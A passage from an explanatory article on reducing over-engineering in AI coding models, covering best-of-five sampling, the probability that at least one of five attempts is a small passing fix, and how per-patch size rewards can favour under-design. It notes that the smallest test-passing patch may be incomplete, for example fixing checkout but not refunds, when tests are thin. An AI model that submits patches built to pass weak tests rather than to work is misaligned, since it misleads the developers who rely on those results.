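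The edits shrank and the models fixed about as many bugs as before. This is encouraging, because the training contained neither Java nor real bugs. But both models are small and fix few of the bugs, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would affect a leading model that edits whole projects.

### Choosing among several answers

A simpler alternative to training is to have the model answer the same request several times and let a person or program pick the best answer. Kadam reports that this rivals most techniques for improving code when every method uses the same amount of computation. A new technique that uses five times as much computation as a single answer should therefore have to beat the best of five ordinary answers.

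For over-engineering, a natural rule is to discard the answers that fail the tests and keep the smallest of the rest. If a model writes a small working repair 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in five attempts is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

A model that writes a simple solution only 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of producing at least one in five attempts. Repeated sampling therefore works best for models that over-engineer occasionally, while models that do so habitually need an instruction or training first. Sampling also combines well with instructions, since an instruction that raises the 2% rate makes each extra attempt more useful.

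Choosing the smallest patch that passes the tests has the same weakness as test-based pruning. When the tests cover too little, that patch may be incomplete. For example, it might fix the checkout page but not handle refunds.

### When a small patch is the wrong goal

A reward for small patches can cause under-design. Suppose a team keeps asking an agent to add export formats to a program. Adding a branch to the existing function takes 20 changed lines per format. Giving each format its own writer takes 80 lines of reorganisation once, and then 10 lines per format. After *n* formats, the team has reviewed

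20*n* lines with branches, or 80 + 10*n* lines with separate writers.

The two are equal at eight formats, and after that the reorganised program takes less work to extend. The reorganisation may be worthwhile sooner, since a change to one writer can't break the others. But a reward calculated separately for each patch compares 20 lines with 90 and favours the branch at every step. If the branch counts as the smallest repair, the reorganisation can easily have an excess above 0.3 and score worse than a patch that doesn't work.

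Zhu and colleagues study local repairs and exclude refactoring and new features, where broader rewrites are intentional. Their results therefore don't show whether the trained model became reluctant to restructure code. LiveCodeBench wouldn't show this either, because its tasks don't involve maintaining a growing program.

SlopCodeBench gives some reason to worry that rewarding small edits in training could worsen code structure. Its agents already tend to add new features to functions that are too long, and Claude Opus 4.7, which makes some of the smallest repairs, had one of the highest erosion scores. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its training rewarded small edits, so this may be a coincidence.

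A developer could limit the risk by penalising size only in tasks where the smallest repair is known and by leaving added tests out of the count. For feature work, the reward could cover a series of changes to the same program, much like the checkpoints in SlopCodeBench. Smaller later changes that still passed their tests would then make up for the penalty on an early reorganisation, while speculative structure that no later change used would still lower the reward.
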